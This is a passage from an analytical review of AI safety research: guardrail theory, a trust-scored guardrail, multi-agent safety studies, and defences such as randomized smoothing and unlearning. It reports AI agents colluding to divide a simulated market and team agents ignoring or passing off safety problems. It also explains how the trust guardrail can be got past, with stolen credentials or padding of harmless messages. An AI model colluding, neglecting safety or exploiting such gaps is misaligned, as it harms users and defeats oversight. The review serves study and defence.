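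Its final chapters extend the argument to LLMs that take actions and to models that handle images, video and sound. The authors also expand the Pareto proposal. They now want to work out mathematically whether some combinations of safety and usefulness are impossible, so that developers don't spend years looking for them. They describe guardrails as necessary but not sufficient, yet repeat the conference paper's claim that a systematic approach can "fully consider and manage the complexity".

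The survey is a useful overview of the field, but its details need checking. It lists Google's Gemini 2.0 among models with publicly released weights, though its weights are not public, and gives GPT-4's size as 176 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never published.

### Does the case hold up?

The conference paper is a position paper, and its evidence is a literature review and a set of example conversations with ChatGPT. Dong and colleagues ran the three tools but report no error rates, and they did not build the guardrail they recommend. The paper makes a good case that existing tools leave important decisions unexamined, but it cannot show that a team following its process would produce a safer product. A direct test would give two teams the same application, have only one follow the full process, and compare the results on requests neither team had seen.

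*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves a limit on what any process can achieve. For an LLM that can produce every possible finite text, a perfect guard, which stops all forbidden texts and lets all permitted ones through, is possible if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given text breaks it.

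If an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, the guard can run it. Conversely, a perfect guard can be used to build such an algorithm. To check a text, the algorithm searches through prompts and random choices until it finds a combination that makes the LLM produce that text. The search always ends because the LLM can produce every text. The algorithm then gives the prompt and the text to the guard, which classifies the text correctly. A policy with no such algorithm therefore cannot have a perfect guard.

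A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because an algorithm can check any text against the list, but if the LLM can write any program, a ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable, because no algorithm can predict this for every program. Every guard for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many harmless texts. This is true even if the guard is a second LLM, and it would also be true of a Type 6 system.

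The theorem weakens Dong and colleagues' case less than it may seem to. Real LLMs have a maximum output length, so their possible outputs are finite, and a perfect guard for a finite set of texts exists in principle, though nobody may know how to build it. The theorem also puts no minimum on a guard's average error, so an imperfect guard can still fail very rarely. The conference paper describes guardrails as suited to "specific, well-defined scenarios" and calls for guarantees within stated limits, not perfection.

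The two papers make largely the same recommendations. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "the system must never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker. This is close to statistical certification, but with the attacker made explicit. The attacker matters because, by their calculation, if attackers make one request in 1,000 and succeed half the time, harmful output gets through in at least one use in 2,000, however well the guardrail performs on ordinary requests. The theorem also supports the proposal to settle requirements before choosing a tool, since the wording of a policy can determine whether anyone can enforce it exactly.

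Newer guard models have answered some of the criticisms of the 2023 tools. Guardrails can now cover more than text, and some can give reasons that a person can check. The 2025 survey describes LlavaGuard, which sorts images into nine risk categories under a written policy and explains its verdicts, and SafeWatch, which does similar work for video. SpeechGuard adds noise to recordings to disrupt attacks hidden in the sound.

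The objection to Llama Guard still applies to LlavaGuard and SafeWatch. Both are learned models, so their verdicts are only as reliable as their training, and explaining a verdict does not guarantee a limit on errors. Dong and colleagues also find that most of the newer systems are tied to one task or one type of input. Conflicts between rules remain unsolved. In a system that takes text, images and sound together, two inputs that are harmless separately may also be harmful in combination.

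## Guardrails that adapt to users, and safety in teams of AI agents

Dong and colleagues warned in the guardrails paper that a filter designed for the public can fail specialists, such as police officers who need to ask about crime. Hu, Dong and Huang (2024) addressed this problem in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models* by proposing a guardrail that gives each user a trust score and releases sensitive material only to users who score highly enough.

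### How the trust score works

The guardrail lets anyone ask a harmless question. If a request breaks the safety rules, it calculates the user's trust score:

T = η·AT + (1 − η)·DT

AT is trust based on an outside authority, such as a university that confirms the user's qualifications. DT is trust that the user has earned in past exchanges. The weight η, from 0 to 1, sets how much AT counts. The user gets an answer if T reaches a threshold β, which is higher for more detailed answers. In a demonstration with questions about explosives, a chemist needed a score of 0.8 for general information and 0.95 for the most dangerous information.

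The formula for trust earned in past exchanges is:

DT = (a + IC·w + 1) / (a + b·n + 2)

- a is the number of safe messages the user has sent, with recent ones counting more
- b is the number of unsafe messages, weighted by age in the same way
- IC is interaction consistency, from 0 to 1, which measures how closely the current message resembles recent ones in meaning
- w is the weight given to consistency
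- n is a multiplier that makes unsafe messages count more than safe ones

For a user with a = 8, IC = 0.8, w = 1 and n = 3, DT is 9.8/10, or 0.98, if there are no unsafe messages. One unsafe message lowers it to 9.8/13, or about 0.75. The user would then need three more safe messages to return to 0.8, if none of the earlier messages had lost weight with age.

Trust is therefore easier to lose than to regain, as Hu and colleagues intended. They also expect attackers with a short history to have a low DT, but this depends on the settings. With the values above, a single safe message gives a user a DT of 0.93.

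AT combines two numbers. NR is the authority's rating of the user, and AR is how relevant the request is to the user's profession. Half of AR comes from a program that compares the meaning of the two texts, and half from several LLMs that debate the question. If several authorities vouch for the user, the guardrail takes a weighted average:

AT = Σ(A·S·C·NR·AR) / Σ(A·S·C)

An authority's weight is the product of its standing (A), how closely its rating matches the user's past behaviour (S), and a confidence level (C) that reflects how many favourable facts it holds about the user.

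For the main experiment, the authors collected 520 harmful prompts and 3,000 harmless ones. They invented the user profiles because real ones are private. They then simulated a trusted expert and measured how many sensitive requests each system allowed inside and outside the expert's field. A good system would allow most requests inside the field and few outside it.

| System | Allowed inside the field | Allowed outside it |
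|---|---|---|
| Trust-based guardrail | 97.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.6% | 6.9% |
| Nvidia NeMo | 48.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 89.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 40.1% | 41.6% |

The fixed guardrails barely distinguished between the two kinds of request. The GPT models did somewhat better but refused most requests of both kinds. Much of the trust-based guardrail's large advantage comes from its design, which measures how well a request fits the user's field. The authors sorted the prompts by the same criterion. The other systems had the information that the user was an expert but had no such measure.

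The harmful prompts came from collections of attacks and toxic conversations. The experiment therefore assumes that an expert who sends one within their own field has a legitimate reason, and none of the simulated experts was dishonest.

### False credentials

If a top-ranked authority vouches for the user, η is 1 and T equals AT. DT then drops out of the main formula. The only remaining check on past behaviour is S, inside AT, but with a single authority this cancels too:

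AT = (A·S·C·NR·AR) / (A·S·C) = NR·AR

If the authority rates a user 0.98 and a request has a relevance of 0.9, T is 0.88, which is enough for general information about explosives. The score is the same whether the user has never sent a harmful request or has just sent 50.

With several authorities, S, the term that compares ratings with behaviour, does have an effect, but only by shifting weight between them. The authors tested each term by removing it, for a user rated highly by middle-ranked authorities. The guardrail was at its most lenient for 61.1% of sensitive requests with S and 52.8% without it, so S made the guardrail more permissive in this test.

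The rules for η also conflict. One sets it to 1 for a top-ranked authority, and another sets it to 0 if the user's average DT falls below a minimum. A top-ranked user with a bad record meets both conditions. If the second rule took priority, a bad record would override rank, but this would not stop someone who steals an account with a clean history.

A person with a stolen top-level credential could therefore get the same answers as its owner. The system rechecks credentials after every ten high-risk exchanges. That would catch a credential the authority has withdrawn, but not one it still believes to be genuine, and a thief could get several dangerous answers before the check. Hu and colleagues claim strong protection against false credentials, but their simulated attack involved only a low-ranked user, whose score fell as intended. For subjects where misuse could be catastrophic, they suggest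 that a human expert should also approve access. This would help, but they did not test it.

For low-ranked users, η is 0, so T equals DT and doesn't depend on whether the request fits their job. With the settings above, someone who quickly sends 20 harmless messages and then a sensitive one would have a score of 0.87, even after the penalty for the sensitive request. The authors raise β for less reliable authorities, so safety depends on how far they raise it. The penalty also lowers the DT of honest specialists with middle-ranked credentials each time they ask a sensitive question for work.

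An authority may consider facts such as job title, social reputation and family background. Reputation and family background could disadvantage people for reasons unrelated to how they would use the information. Hu and colleagues reply that users can rebuild trust through good behaviour, but nobody can change their family background that way.

### The case against aligning agents one by one

*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, October 2025) is about systems in which several LLM-based agents exchange messages and act on a shared task. Dong is the second of nine authors. The paper develops a position paper that the same nine people posted in February 2025.

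They mainly argue that well-behaved agents do not necessarily make a well-behaved system. For example, a driverless car might warn others to slow down because of road conditions. If one car brakes hard and the car behind it slows only slightly, both have followed the warning, but they may collide. Developers mostly test and train agents one at a time, so they can miss such failures.

The authors divide the problem into agreement, uncertainty and security. They define agreement as agents understanding one another and reaching coherent decisions. Agents may fail to agree because they have different information or goals, or because of the order in which they speak. For example, the group may settle on one plan if agent A proposes first and a different plan if agent B does.

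Uncertainty can grow as agents exchange messages. One agent may state something false, others may repeat it, and an agent that had the right answer may switch to the majority's. Most existing measures assess the uncertainty of a single answer. Hu and colleagues want methods that track uncertainty through a whole conversation and put a statistical limit on how far the group can drift from the facts.

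The security threats include false documents, attacks that spread from agent to agent, and collusion. The authors cite a study in which LLM agents divided up a simulated market among themselves without being told to. They recommend monitoring the system while it runs and recording where each claim came from, because examining logs afterwards is too late to prevent harm. They reviewed ten types of application, from software development to financial trading, and judged that none had adequate safeguards against such attacks.

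They also want humans and AI to share oversight. People would translate ethical principles into technical requirements during design, build in safety checks during development, assess real performance at deployment, and watch for new problems during maintenance. AI moderators would handle routine monitoring and leave ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases to humans. This division of work is practical, but the authors warn that LLM judges can share the biases of the agents they judge, and do not explain how AI moderators would avoid this.

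Hu and colleagues argue that a verifier can check the agents' arguments instead of their internal workings, which is their reply to the objection that nobody can formally verify systems this large. They cite a debate protocol in which a simple verifier checks only a fixed number of steps, and an honest agent can win even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. They also argue that a model's own probabilities are an inadequate measure of uncertainty, because they can fail to reflect the meaning and context of an answer. They do not address the most direct objection to their title, that agents with good enough individual training might also behave well together.

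### Experiments on agent teams

Experiments from 2026 support the main claim of the position paper, which has no experiments of its own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because even one that treated 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

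Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who could not message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

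Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and when they found a problem, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's job. This cause does not fit neatly under agreement, uncertainty or security. The agents shared goals, and nobody attacked them.

On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, and neither did telling every coder that they were responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one coder the authority to fix any part of the program. This supports the position paper's call for explicit roles, but it is not evidence for human oversight, because the role went to an AI agent. The remedy is much simpler than the statistical methods that Hu and colleagues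 recommend.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

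In another test, agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. In 80% of the cases the teams missed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still did not get an appointment in time. This figure was only 47% for Sonnet 5, so missing information mattered more for that model.

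Better communication therefore solves only part of the problem. Across the clinic tests, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message each other directly, though they could still read shared patient notes. Clear instructions helped much more. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. These experiments measure how well the teams did their job, which is not always the same as safety, though missing an urgent appointment is clearly a failure of both.

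Sometimes agents need to make different choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. This rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its prompt, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Different numbers also helped groups using Gemini, but not those using Haiku. A system that rewards agents for thinking alike could make them even less likely to choose differently.

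### A defence against misleading messages

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) considers a group in which some agents send false information, whereas the experiments above included no hostile agents. Dong is the second of four authors and the corresponding author. The paper appeared in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, and its intended uses include groups of drones that have to agree on a formation.

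Each agent holds a number between 0 and 1, which could represent a position or an opinion, and the group tries to agree on a common value. Before accepting a neighbour's number, an agent queries the neighbour several times with slight random changes. It then makes its own decision several times, again with random noise in the inputs. It discards the most extreme results and averages the rest. To save computation, it starts with a few samples and takes more only if they vary widely.

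The authors adapt the theorem behind randomised smoothing. An agent's most common decision stays the same if the total change to its inputs is smaller than:

(σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the size of the random noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common decision, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most common one. Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance from the centre of a normal curve, in standard deviations. If σ is 0.1, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.13.

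In a simulation, ten agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo were arranged in a ring and communicated only with their neighbours. False messages pushed the honest agents an average of 0.1251 away from the values they would otherwise have reached. The defence cut this deviation by about 90%, to 0.0129. It also kept ten simulated drones close to their intended formation.

The result is promising, but the guarantee is narrower than it looks. The theorem covers the most common decision among an agent's noisy attempts, but the agent uses an average, which may be different. The theorem also covers only one decision by one agent. Hu and colleagues argue that errors shrink as they pass through the network, but they support this with an approximate formula rather than a proof. An agent that gives the same false answer every time would also pass the repeated-question check, a weakness that semantic entropy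 shares.

### Changing the model or its actions

Dong has also worked on methods that change the model itself. In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) try to preserve an LLM's refusals during fine-tuning (further training for a new task). They use LoRA, which reduces the computing power needed for fine-tuning by training only small additions to a model's layers, and delete the additions that depart most from the direction in which earlier safety training had moved the model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on data with some harmful examples, and 6.9% after pruning. On Llama-3-8B, a rival method, Vaccine, did better than pruning, with a rate of 7.4% against 8.9%. The test counts an attack as successful if the answer lacks phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is a crude measure of harm. Dong is the second of four authors.

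*FALCON* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removes dangerous knowledge from a model. It finds the layer where this knowledge overlaps least with useful knowledge, then trains the model to represent the dangerous material differently while keeping the rest stable. On Yi-6B-Chat, the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 65.4% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge fell only from 61.8% to 60.3%. An automated search for prompts that would bring the knowledge back raised the biology score to just 28.9%. The paper tests only fairly small text models. Dong is the sixth of seven authors.

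*Tapas Are Free!* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents TAPA, a system that combines an LLM with explicit programs. A trained agent chooses a general action, such as "defend", and a small program carries it out. If performance drops, an LLM rewrites the program, and the system tests the new version in a simulation before using it. In simulated attacks that flood a network with traffic, TAPA kept the network running 77.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best system with fixed programs and 27.6% for an LLM that made every decision itself. Each scenario lasted only five seconds, and simulated tests cannot rule out failures under conditions that the simulation omits. Dong is the second of four authors on the paper, which appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.
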